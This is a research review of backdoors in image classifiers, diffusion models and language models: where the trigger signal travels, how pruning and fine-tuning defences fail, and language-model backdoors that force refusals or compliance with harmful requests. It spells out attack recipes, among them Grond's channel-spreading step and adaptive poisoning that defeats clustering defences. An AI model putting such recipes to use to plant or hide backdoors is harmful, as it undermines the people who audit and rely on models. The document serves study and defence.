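The architectures did not rank consistently across datasets. ViT-Small was highest on SVHN and practically tied with the ConvNet on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB the standard deviations were between 24 and 29 points, so the differences there could easily be due to chance. ResNet-18 was lowest on two of the three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its skip connections especially help a trigger. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the variation between seeds to how strongly the trigger registers at the end of the encoder.

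The clean-network figures matter because some triggers pushed images into the target class even without a backdoor. For the ConvNet on SVHN, the altered weights account for about 47 of the 75.5 points. Altering the weights also lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.8% to 78.3%, while ViT-Small lost less than 1.5 points on every dataset.

The experiment shows that an attacker can find, for each of the three encoders, a faint perturbation that reaches the output even though the encoder hadn't learned it. It doesn't show that one fixed patch would reach the output equally well in all three, because the attacker optimises a new trigger for each encoder. An architecture that blocked most patterns and passed a few could still have a high attack success rate in this test.

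The results for persistence are just as mixed. When Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on 1% of the training data for 20 epochs, ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed at 99% or more for the ConvNet and ViT-Small. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB, it fell from 60.8% to 21.9%.

### Pretraining, image size and the training recipe

Networks with the same name may have been prepared very differently. On CIFAR-10, the clean ResNet-18 used by Choudhary and colleagues was 86.8% accurate, while the pretrained ResNet-18 used by Doan and colleagues was 96.77% accurate after backdooring. This gap is larger than many of those between architectures.

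Pretraining probably matters most for transformers. A large, pretrained transformer already has features that can respond to an unusual patch, so the low ASR of ViT-Base in the federated study is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was pretrained. Subramanya and colleagues also compared frozen networks with different pretraining recipes. They point out that the transformers among these networks share a training framework, which makes comparing ViT with ResMLP fairer than comparing ViT with VGG.

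Input size changes how far attention could dilute a patch. Enlarging a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image to 224 pixels makes a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner 21 pixels wide, so it touches four of the 196 tiles. If the image stays at 32 pixels, it has only four 16-pixel tiles, and the patch sits in one. With equal attention, that tile has a weight of 20%, compared with 0.5% for each tile in the enlarged image.

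Model size can't explain every result. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small were both more vulnerable to the one-tile square than either ResNet-18 or ResNet-50, even though DeiT-Tiny has about half as many parameters as ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small is slightly smaller than ResNet-50. But size can matter within one family. At the lower poisoning rate that Zhu and colleagues tried, only the largest of their three vision transformers learned the backdoor, so testing only one size could make a design look safe or vulnerable depending on the size chosen.

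## Where the trigger signal sits inside a backdoored image model

An attack success rate (ASR) describes only a network's output. Two networks with an ASR of 97% might carry the trigger's signal differently, one in a handful of channels and the other in hundreds. Researchers have to record what happens inside each network to tell them apart.

### Neurons that respond together

In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for links between distant layers of backdoored (or "Trojaned") networks. They ran a set of images through a network and recorded each neuron's response to every image. They then computed the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons, whether or not the architecture connects them, and used 1 − ρ as the distance between the two. Neurons that respond to the same images are therefore close together, even if they are in different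 layers.

Persistent homology describes the shape of the resulting cloud of points. We draw a line between two points if their distance is below a threshold, fill in a triangle once all three sides are drawn, and gradually raise the threshold. As it rises, groups of points merge, and loops appear and later get filled in. A loop's persistence is the range of thresholds over which it stays open.

A strong link between a shallow neuron and a deep one can produce a long-lasting loop. For example, four neurons A, B, C and D might sit in successive layers, with A nearest the input. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.6 (distance 0.4), and neurons two layers apart have a correlation of 0.3 (distance 0.7). If A and D have a correlation of only 0.1, the lines drawn at 0.4 form an open chain. The lines A–C and B–D appear at 0.7 and fill in two triangles, so A–D encloses no hole when it appears at 0.9.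 If A and D instead have a correlation of 0.6, A–D appears at 0.4 with the others and closes a loop, which stays open until 0.7 and so has a persistence of 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18 networks on clean MNIST digits and another 70 on poisoned ones, then gave all 140 the same mixture of clean and triggered images. In the backdoored networks, groups of neurons merged at smaller distances, which means the neurons were more strongly correlated on average. The most persistent loop also tended to last longer. Both differences were significant at the 1% level. In backdoored networks this loop often contained a link between a shallow layer and a deep one, which was rare in clean networks.

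They call this link a "short cut", although it is a correlation and not a connection in the architecture. Their explanation is that a shallow neuron detects the small trigger and the final answer depends heavily on that detection. On average, the links crossed more layers in the backdoored networks, but only about 10 of the 70 had clearly long ones.

### A signature in a network without skip connections

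A defender usually has no triggered images, so Zheng and colleagues built a detector that needs only a few clean ones. It changes their pixels to produce more inputs, computes 12 topological features from the neurons' responses, and passes them to a small classifier trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector ranks a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The competition networks come from TrojAI, a public contest in backdoor detection, and classify artificial traffic signs.

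| Networks | Skip connections | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | None | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | Residual | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Residual | 0.97 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | Dense | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, competition | Residual | 0.87 |
| DenseNet-121, competition | Dense | 0.69 |

LeNet-5 is a small, old plain network, so whatever the detector picks up there can't depend on skip connections. The rival methods in the same test reached an AUC of at most 0.62 on LeNet-5. If skip connections produced the signature, we might also expect it to be clearest in DenseNet, which has the most of them, but DenseNet had a lower AUC than ResNet on both CIFAR-10 and the competition data. (Clean DenseNets may already have strong correlations between distant layers, because later layers receive copies of earlier outputs. That would make a backdoor harder to spot.)

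The LeNet-5 result doesn't show that backdoors in LeNet-5 produce long loops. The network has only a few layers, so its "shallow" and "deep" layers are close together, and the detector could be relying on the general rise in correlation. Each of the five repeated tests also used only a fifth of the 120 to 140 networks, which is too few to conclude much from the gap between 0.89 and 0.97.

In a plain network, two distant neurons can be more strongly correlated with each other than with the neurons between them, even though the signal has to pass through the middle layers. This can happen when the signal is spread across many neurons. Suppose an early neuron A is connected to a later neuron D through 20 neurons, each of which carries A's signal plus independent noise and has a correlation of only 0.3 with A. If D adds up all 20, most of the noise averages out and D's correlation with A is about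 0.8. A signal can therefore be faint in every neuron of one layer and still be strong in the next, which counts against the assumption that dispersed representations must weaken a trigger.

None of this identifies the trigger's route. In the experiment with 140 networks, the trigger caused both the early detector and the neurons near the target class to respond, so their responses would be correlated whether the signal had travelled through skip connections, residual branches or both. Finding the route requires an intervention, such as blocking one connection and checking whether the deep neurons still respond. The AUC figures are even less direct evidence, because the detector's inputs don't contain the trigger.

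### Few channels or many

A more direct measure compares the same image with and without the trigger. A channel is the set of values that one convolution filter produces across the image. The trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel k in layer l is

TAC = (1/N) Σ ‖f_l^k(x) − f_l^k(x′)‖

where f_l^k is the channel's output, x′ is image x with the trigger added, and the sum runs over N clean images. This is the difference d_l from the theory of small perturbations, measured one channel at a time. The calculation needs the real trigger, so TAC is a research tool and not a practical defence.

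TAC helps explain why pruning can remove a backdoor. Suppose the trigger raises the score for "automobile" by 30 points, and the model picks that label if the increase is at least 20. If 5 of a layer's 512 channels contribute 6 points each, removing them disables the trigger and leaves 507 channels for ordinary images. If 300 channels contribute 0.1 points each, removing five of them only reduces the increase to 29.5 points. The defender would have to remove more than 100 of them, about a fifth of the layer, which would probably damage normal classification.

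Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, calculated trigger-activated change (TAC), a measure of how much the trigger changes a channel's activation, for 512 channels near the end of backdoored ResNet-18 networks. A few channels had much higher TAC than the rest. For all ten ordinary attacks tested this way, removing the channels above some threshold made the attack success rate low while accuracy on clean images stayed high. By this test, these backdoors were concentrated in the high-TAC channels, even when the trigger was spread over the whole picture.

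A backdoor can depend on very few channels and still withstand random damage. Li, Zhang and Ma randomly switched off 95% of a block's outputs and still saw attack success rates above 90%. This seems to conflict with the backdoor depending on few channels, but both can be true if the outputs they switched off were individual values instead of whole channels. A channel with a 4×4 map has 16 values, so four channels have 64. With 95% of values switched off at random, the chance that at least one of those 64 stays on is about 96%.

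### Spreading a backdoor on purpose

Xu and colleagues then designed an attack, called Grond, that avoids such prominent channels. The attacker controls the whole training process.

1. Using a clean network, the attacker computes one faint pattern that pushes most images towards the target class. It changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.
2. The attacker adds this pattern to some training images of the target class, leaves their labels correct, and trains the network.
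3. After each pass through the data, the attacker calculates an upper limit on how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input. This is the same quantity that channel Lipschitz pruning uses. Any channel more than three standard deviations above its layer's average has its weights replaced by the layer's mean weights.

Step 3 keeps weakening any channel that starts to dominate, so training has to link the trigger to the target class through many channels. Setting the weights to zero instead stopped the network from learning.

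The table compares attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10, in percent, averaged separately over four pruning defences and five fine-tuning defences. Narcissus is another attack with an optimised trigger and correct labels, but it has no spreading step. DFBA is the most concentrated attack, since it edits a single neuron in each layer before the output.

| Attack | No defence | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
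|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 33.90 | 29.81 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 2.59 | 1.55 |
| DFBA | 100 | 5.01 | 54.59 |
| Narcissus | 99.64 | 84.53 | 64.19 |
| Grond | 98.04 | 91.71 | 93.44 |

Grond survived more pruning than any other attack, but Narcissus also survived most of it, so the type of trigger may explain much of the resistance. How easily a concentrated backdoor can be removed depends on the method. For DFBA, pruning neurons that were inactive on clean images cut the ASR to 0.03%, while two of the fine-tuning methods left it at 100%.

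Xu and colleagues also trained an InceptionNeXt network with the same trigger but without the spreading step, which isolates the effect of spreading. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that targets unusually large weights, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) in this network from 96.81% to 2.37%. With the spreading step, ASR after FT-SAM was 92.02%, which is good evidence that the step makes a backdoor more persistent. Xu and colleagues conclude that channel Lipschitz pruning can also defeat the attack when the step is omitted, but in InceptionNeXt the pruning left ASR above 96% with or without the step.

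Adding the step to other attacks helped BadNets and Blended backdoors survive a different pruning defence but made little difference for WaNet. Xu and colleagues suggest that an image change as subtle as WaNet's needs a few prominent features to activate the backdoor.

A trigger designed on ResNet-18 also worked on other architectures, with an attack success rate before any defence of 95.31% on VGG16 and 95.62% on DenseNet-121. After FT-SAM, the rate was 78.42% on VGG16 and 23.88% on DenseNet-121. After I-BAU, which fine-tunes a network to resist harmful perturbations, DenseNet-121 had the higher rate, at 48.14% compared with 14.53% on VGG16. Skip connections therefore didn't make the backdoor consistently more or less persistent in this comparison.

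### Why pruning can fail without dispersal

A backdoor can also survive pruning because it shares neurons with normal classification. For example, a backdoor concentrated in three neurons would still be difficult to prune if the network also needed those neurons to recognise trucks, because removing them would reduce accuracy.

*BadPatches* (2025) examines vision transformers that send each image tile to a few specialised subnetworks. Pruning the neurons least active on clean images lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 2.4%. The paper attributes this to the backdoor's entanglement with ordinary features, which kept its neurons active on clean images. Fine-tuning after pruning reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor to 3.8%, but a backdoor designed around the routing of tiles to subnetworks still had an ASR of 31.4%.

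*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar failure in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses. The poisoned examples had correct labels. Pruning left ASR unchanged in three cases and lowered it by at most 28 percentage points in the others. The largest drops varied widely between training runs. The study attributes pruning's limited effect to the trigger being learned by neurons that clean inputs already use.

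Neither result shows how many neurons carried the backdoor. The Grond result is ambiguous in the same way. When Xu and colleagues removed the channels with the highest TAC, BA fell too. They take this as a sign that the backdoor spreads over many channels, but Grond's trigger imitates ordinary features of the target class, so BA could also have fallen because the trigger and clean images use the same channels. Counting how many channels account for, say, 90% of the trigger's effect on the target score would help separate the two explanations.

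### Do triggered images form a cluster of their own?

TAC treats channels separately. Another approach is to examine the latent representation, here meaning all the values that enter the network's last linear layer. In a poisoned training set, the images labeled "automobile" include real automobiles and pictures of other things stamped with the trigger. A backdoored network usually represents these as two distinct clusters, a tendency called latent separability.

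Many defences use these clusters to find and delete poisoned images. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and that an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) violated the assumption that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters.

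They see two likely reasons for the clusters. The network may learn such a strong signal for the trigger that it overwhelms everything else in the image, or it may learn a separate rule that ignores the rest of the image. Their attacks discourage both by adding the trigger to some images that keep their correct labels, so the network has to consider the rest of the image too. These extra images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates with a faint or partial trigger in training and a stronger one afterwards. In the patch version, each poisoned image carries one of four half-transparent patches, and the attacker later uses two opaque patches at once.

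The tests used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images assigned to the target class. A silhouette score measures how separate the stamped images are from real automobiles. If a stamped image is on average 4 units from other stamped images and 6 from real automobiles, it scores (6 − 4)/6 = 0.33. The overall score is the average over all images. The last two columns show how well SPECTRE, the strongest clustering defence in the test, removed the poisoned images.

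| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score | Poisoned images removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 0.26 | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0% | 94.8% |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 6.9% | 69.0% |

The adaptive patch had nearly the same attack success rate as BadNets with less than a fifth of the separation. The separation was measured on poisoned training images, which carry the weakened trigger. The full trigger might produce a much stronger signal, and the attack relies on this. The result therefore doesn't show that a trigger's signal can be weak in the last layer and still determine the answer.

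Qi and colleagues could still see some separation between poisoned and clean images when they used the known labels to find the plane that best divided the two groups. The attacks also became less stealthy with 1,000 poisoned images.

Weak clusters don't guarantee that a backdoor will survive pruning. In tests by Xu and colleagues, three of the four pruning methods left the adaptive blend's ASR above 67%. The fourth reduced it to 1.56%, but also lowered BA from 92.74% to 78.63%.

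### A direction the network already has

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor along a direction that a trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. Choudhary and colleagues had also edited the weights of trained classifiers, but chose their features at random.

The attacker inserts an extra linear layer before the output and trains the network on clean data. The next step is to find the direction in that layer that best separates a source class from a target class, keep its largest entries, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction ν. If the layer's weights have variance σ², the attacker transforms them so that, roughly, their covariance becomes

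σ²I + θνν^T

The variance along ν rises from σ² to σ² + θ, and the variance in other directions stays about the same. With σ² = 0.001 and θ = 0.1, for example, weights along ν would typically become about ten times larger. The attacker then merges the extra layer into the output layer, so only the output layer's weights differ from the clean network's. Finally, the attacker optimises a trigger that shifts images of the source class along ν.

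Across eight pairs of classes per architecture, the attack success rate for each pair, averaged over ten random seeds, was between 85% and 98% on ResNet-18 and between 87% and 100% on a vision transformer. But the same triggers also often worked on the unmodified networks, with success rates of 19% to 89% on ResNet-18 and 0% to 96% on the transformer. For the trigger meant to make the transformer classify automobiles as trucks, the modification raised the success rate only from 91% to 95%.

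The tests of both architectures share three pairs of medical classes. Each cell shows ASR on the original network, then on the modified one.

| Source and target | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Basophil to eosinophil (white blood cells) | 19% / 96% | 0% / 89% |
| Melanoma to dermatofibroma (skin lesions) | 57% / 98% | 52% / 97% |
| Lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% / 88% | 28% / 87% |

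The final ASRs are very similar, but the comparison isn't a fair test of architecture because Eggen and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each network. They multiplied the trigger by 0.5 for ResNet-18 and by 2 for the transformer, and for each pair they adjusted how strongly they penalised visible triggers. The results show that both networks can pass an optimised perturbation through layers that the attack left unchanged. Both networks have skip connections throughout, so the results don't show whether a network without them would do the same.

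This backdoor uses only one direction, but it is hard to prune because the network also relies on that direction for ordinary images. After pruning that lowered BA by up to about five points, ASR ranged from 66% to 100% on ResNet-18 and from 44% to 100% on the transformer. The modification itself lowered BA by as much as nine points on ResNet-18 and at most three on the transformer. Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can detect the change in the weights.

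### Which parts of a diffusion model need to change

Another way to locate a backdoor is to limit which weights the attacker may change. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does this with diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The networks first shrink the representation and then enlarge it again. The trigger, a special character or phrase in the text prompt, makes the model produce the attacker's chosen image.

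The attack fine-tunes parts of the enlarging half and freezes everything else. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, changing 18 million of 1,066 million parameters, or less than 2%, gave an attack success rate of 99.95%. Training more blocks didn't reliably help, and training too many could weaken the backdoor.

The chosen blocks contain residual convolution layers, transformer layers and normalisation layers. Fine-tuning only one type of layer was not enough to establish the backdoor. The paper is inconsistent about which two types are enough. Its text says that normalisation and transformer layers together can do it, with some loss of image quality, but the caption of the corresponding figure says that an attack needs at least the residual and transformer layers.

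The experiment shows which weights have to change for the model to learn the backdoor, but not which components carry its signal. Frozen layers still process their inputs, and all the skip connections stayed in place, so either could carry it. The trigger is in the text prompt, which enters through attention layers inside the blocks, so it doesn't have to cross the whole network as a patch in an image does. The backdoor may need the transformer layers only because the trigger enters there.

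### Mixing the signal and spreading the backdoor

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is about mixing, which might weaken a local trigger. Evidence that spreading a backdoor over many channels makes it persistent therefore neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of spreading in an InceptionNeXt experiment that kept the trigger and architecture fixed and changed only the spreading step. They tested only one network and didn't count the channels involved.

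There is much less evidence on mixing. Subramanya and colleagues replaced a transformer's self-attention with fixed mixing layers, but this compared two kinds of mixing rather than different amounts of it. A direct test would train transformers that differ only in how far attention can reach, stamp the same patch on their inputs, and measure TAC at every layer relative to the size of the activations. If mixing dilutes the patch, the patch's relative signal should shrink sooner in transformers whose attention reaches farther. The test would also need to add up the effect across channels, because 20 faint copies of a signal can be enough for the next layer to restore it.

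## Backdoors in the residual stream of language models

Researchers have traced a trigger's signal from layer to layer in language models by replacing parts of a running model's internal state and checking whether the backdoor still works. This gives more direct evidence of the signal's route than most work on image classifiers does.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Each token has a vector that runs through all the layers, called the residual stream. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, write the effect of layer i on this vector as

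h_i = h_{i−1} + a_i + m_i

where a_i is the output of the attention step and m_i is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. The attention step reads h_{i−1}, the MLP reads h_{i−1} + a_i, and each adds its result to the stream. The two steps are the layer's residual branches, and the skip connections carry the running total.

As in vision transformers, only attention moves information between tokens, but in language models it moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The stream at the last token is therefore the only one with access to the whole input, and the model uses it to predict the next token. Each attention step is a sum of the outputs of many "heads" that work in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this decomposition, which lets researchers change one head's contribution at a time.

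### A trigger in two layers

Suppose the residual stream at the last token holds two numbers. The first records whether the trigger is present, and the second is the score for continuing in French rather than English. An English prompt starts at (0, −1). In layer 1, an attention head finds the trigger and adds (1, 0), which gives (1, −1). In layer 2, the MLP multiplies the first number by three and adds the result to the second. Whether the model continues in French depends on how the layer 1 MLP changes these numbers before they reach layer 2.

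| MLP in layer 1 adds | Stream after layer 1 | Stream after layer 2 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | French |
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | (2, 5) | French, by a wider margin |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | English |

The three rows show the trigger's trace carried forward, amplified and overwritten. All the skip connections are intact in each case.

The timing of a repair also matters. Setting the first number to zero after layer 1 prevents the switch to French, but doing the same after layer 2 leaves (0, 2), which still produces French. Cutting the skip connection around the MLP in layer 1 would erase the trace in the first row, along with everything else in the stream.

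### Early layers in GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, made an early attempt to locate a backdoor in a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on text in which 3% of the samples contained a three-word trigger and a toxic sentence. They defined attack success rate (ASR) as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the model's output. The backdoor was weak, with an ASR of only 0.29.

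They then replaced one attention step or MLP at a time with its average output on text without the trigger. Replacing the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered ASR to between 0.13 and 0.19. The other replacements in layers 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.30, and those in later layers had no significant effect. Replacing either part of layer 1 made the output incoherent, so the lower ASR there means little. Replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together gave an ASR of 0.12, hardly lower than the 0.13 for layer 3 alone.

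In another experiment, Lamparth and Reuel froze one MLP while the model trained on the poisoned text. Freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 lowered ASR to between 0.12 and 0.14, about as much as freezing the one in layer 2, even though replacing those later MLPs in the finished model had almost no effect. The layers that hold a backdoor in a finished model are evidently a poor guide to which layers are needed to create it during training.

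Replacing an MLP removes a residual branch but leaves every skip connection in place, as Veit and colleagues' deletions did in image classifiers. The same is true of the later experiments on attention heads.

### Removing attention heads from chat models

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by fine-tuning them on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The backdoors made the models label world news as sport, refuse every request, or comply with harmful requests.

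To rank the heads, they averaged each head's output over triggered inputs, inserted that average into a run without the trigger, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's output became. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero on triggered inputs. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model and backdoor | No heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
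|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100 | 95.16 | 29.03 | 9.68 |
| Llama-2, refusal | 100 | 99.22 | 98.44 | 69.53 |
| Llama-2, harmful requests | 75.78 | 11.72 | 7.81 | 3.52 |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.94 | 85.48 | 59.68 | 30.65 |
| Qwen2.5, refusal | 100 | 87.50 | 82.42 | 90.62 |
| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 78.91 | 77.34 | 66.80 | 54.30 |

Removing about 3% of the attention heads, or 32, reduced the attack success rate by over 90% in only two of the six cases, both on Llama-2, though the paper's abstract states the result without this limit. Backdoors in the same model differed greatly in how much they relied on a few heads.

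Editing the residual stream worked better. Yu and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top 32 attention heads to get a "backdoor vector", then subtracted it from the stream at the last token in a single layer. At the best layer for each backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 5% for all three Llama-2 backdoors. In Qwen2.5, it lowered ASR to 0% for the wrong label, 25% for refusal and 55.86% for harmful requests. Adding the vector to the stream on inputs without a trigger raised ASR from zero to between 26.56% and 100%.

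The vector worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. This fits the two-layer example, where it is too late to remove the trace once the model has acted on it. But for the refusal backdoor in Llama-2, the vector includes the output of a head in layer 30, so it can't simply be a copy of what the residual stream contains at an earlier layer.

The refusal results also look weaker under a stricter test. A replication on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, points out that the attack success rate (ASR) in those results counts only one exact sentence, beginning "I am sorry". With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the replication found an ASR of 65% on new inputs, but about 99% of the answers were still refusals, many beginning "We are sorry" instead. The trigger's signal had therefore reached the output without those heads.

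Subtracting the vector from Llama-2 cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 95% but restored only 46% of the good answers the model would normally give. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 75% and 28%. Choosing the layer by ASR was also misleading, because on Llama-2 layer 20 gave the lowest ASR but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found more dependence on individual heads. Within the layers most important to the backdoor, disrupting a single head reduced the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%. The disruption made the head attend equally to all earlier tokens instead of setting its output to zero, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Yu and colleagues.

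### Following one trigger from input to output

The most detailed tracing uses Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin sequence makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared real triggers with made-up Latin phrases in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Of the ten attention heads that responded most to the trigger, three to six were also among the ten that did most to represent the output language in ordinary text, far more than chance would produce.

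Removing the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text poorly, so we can't tell from this result how far the attack success rate would have fallen.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used activation patching to follow the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in its place, then copied one component's output from the triggered run into the noisy run. For example, if French leads English by 5.5 with the trigger and by −0.5 with noise, and copying the component's output raises the lead to 2.5, the component has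 recovered half of the effect.

Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 moved information about the trigger into the residual stream at the last token. No single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered 20% to 25%. The MLP in the last layer, which turned the signal into a preference for French words, recovered about 63%.

In between, no MLP made a positive contribution. Yet replacing the last token's residual stream with its noisy version, at any layer, stopped the switch to French. Simple classifiers trained to distinguish French from English labeled the triggered stream as English through much of the middle of the network. These results suggest that the skip connections carried the signal through these layers in a form unlike ordinary French.

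This is the best evidence so far that skip connections carry a trigger forward, but it is not conclusive. Patching one MLP at a time could miss an effect that many MLPs produce together. The attention step in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues found three heads in layers 27 and 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model that responded strongly to the French trigger, in a region where Kulumba and colleagues report no helpful component.

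The dependence on the last token is partly built in, because the model always predicts from that position. The more informative result is that later attention steps didn't gather the trigger again from earlier tokens after the replacement. Replacing the whole stream isn't a selective repair, because it could also make the model produce nonsense.

### Editing the stream or a single branch

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried a finer intervention on the same family of models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream that detected the trigger almost perfectly.

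Only the features in the residual stream gave much control over the backdoor. Removing them cut the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%, and the share in German from 92% to zero. Removing attention or MLP features rarely made much difference. In one French run, an attention feature detected the trigger perfectly, but removing the attention features had no effect.

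Attention and MLPs may still be important to the backdoor despite this result. By layer 15, the stream contains the sum of everything the earlier layers added, while the attention output at layer 15 contains only that layer's addition. Removing a feature from the stream can therefore remove what many earlier branches added.

Removing features after the last layer did not reduce the share of French continuations, which rose from 71% to 77%. Presumably the last MLP had already converted the trigger's signal into a preference for French, as in the (0, 2) case in the two-layer example.

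### Training for smaller changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, propose a defence that needs neither the trigger nor its location. They observed that a trigger made the stream change direction abruptly between successive layers of a backdoored Llama-2-7B, especially in the early and middle layers. Their defence fine-tunes the model to change direction less. For layer l and a text of T tokens, the consistency loss is

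L_cons(l) = (1/T) Σ (1 − cos(h_l, h_{l−1}))

where the sum runs over the tokens. The loss is zero if the stream keeps its direction, 1 if it turns by a right angle, and 2 if it reverses. CROW averages this over the layers.

A model might have a low loss on clean text and still react violently to a trigger. CROW therefore moves every number in the input vectors by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the consistency loss, and then trains on

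L_total = L_LM + α·L_cons,adv

where L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_cons,adv is the consistency loss on the disturbed input, and α sets its weight. The training uses 100 clean examples and takes under four minutes.

The table shows attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples for comparison. The first six rows are averages over five attacks. In the sentiment rows, the trigger biases the tone of the answer, and in the code rows it makes the model insert an unwanted command.

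| Model and backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15 | 10.17 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09 | 66.41 | 4.72 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23 | 30.31 | 2.08 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 | 62.97 | 7.00 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33 | 42.51 | 1.81 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 | 78.36 | 1.72 |
| CodeLlama-7B, code | 63.41 | 3.07 | 0.87 |
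| CodeLlama-13B, code | 72.97 | 9.92 | 2.99 |

Min and colleagues write that CROW consistently brings the attack success rate below 5%, but some individual backdoors stayed well above that, which the averages don't show. One refusal backdoor still worked 19.63% of the time on Llama-2-7B, and another worked 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B. Raising α reduced the first to below 3%. (The paper gives the average success rate of refusal backdoors on undefended Llama-2-7B as 92.09%, but its five entries average 84.09%.)

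CROW probably weakens a model's ability to amplify a trigger and convert it into an answer more than its ability to carry the trigger through the residual stream. In the two-layer example, the step from (1, −1) to (1, 2) turns the stream by more than a right angle and has a loss of 1.32. If training weakened the last MLP until it added only 0.3 to the French score, the stream would end at (1, −0.7), with a loss of about 0.015. The model would continue in English, but the trigger's trace would remain in the stream at full strength.

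Min and colleagues' theory supports the same conclusion. They argue that CROW holds each layer's gain near 1, so a small difference at the input stays about the same size instead of growing. But a gain near 1 doesn't erase the difference either. Weaker residual branches are also less able to cancel what the skip connections carry.

The loss and the gain are less closely linked than the theory suggests, because a layer can change the stream very little on the training examples and still respond strongly to an unfamiliar input. The disturbed inputs reduce this problem, but they may not resemble the real trigger. A test on a model with no backdoor does suggest that CROW has a general damping effect. With α at 11, CROW reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests) from 63% to 29%.

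### What the number of poisoned documents says about depth

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents to backdoor models of every size. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Other experiments in the same paper also support the importance of the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

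Larger models didn't need more poisoned examples, which they should have needed if every extra layer weakened a trigger and training couldn't compensate. This is evidence against depth weakening triggers strongly, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed because the larger models were also wider. The number of poisoned examples needed measures how easily a model learns a backdoor, which Seddik and Seddik's feature-learning theory addresses, rather than how the signal crosses the trained layers.

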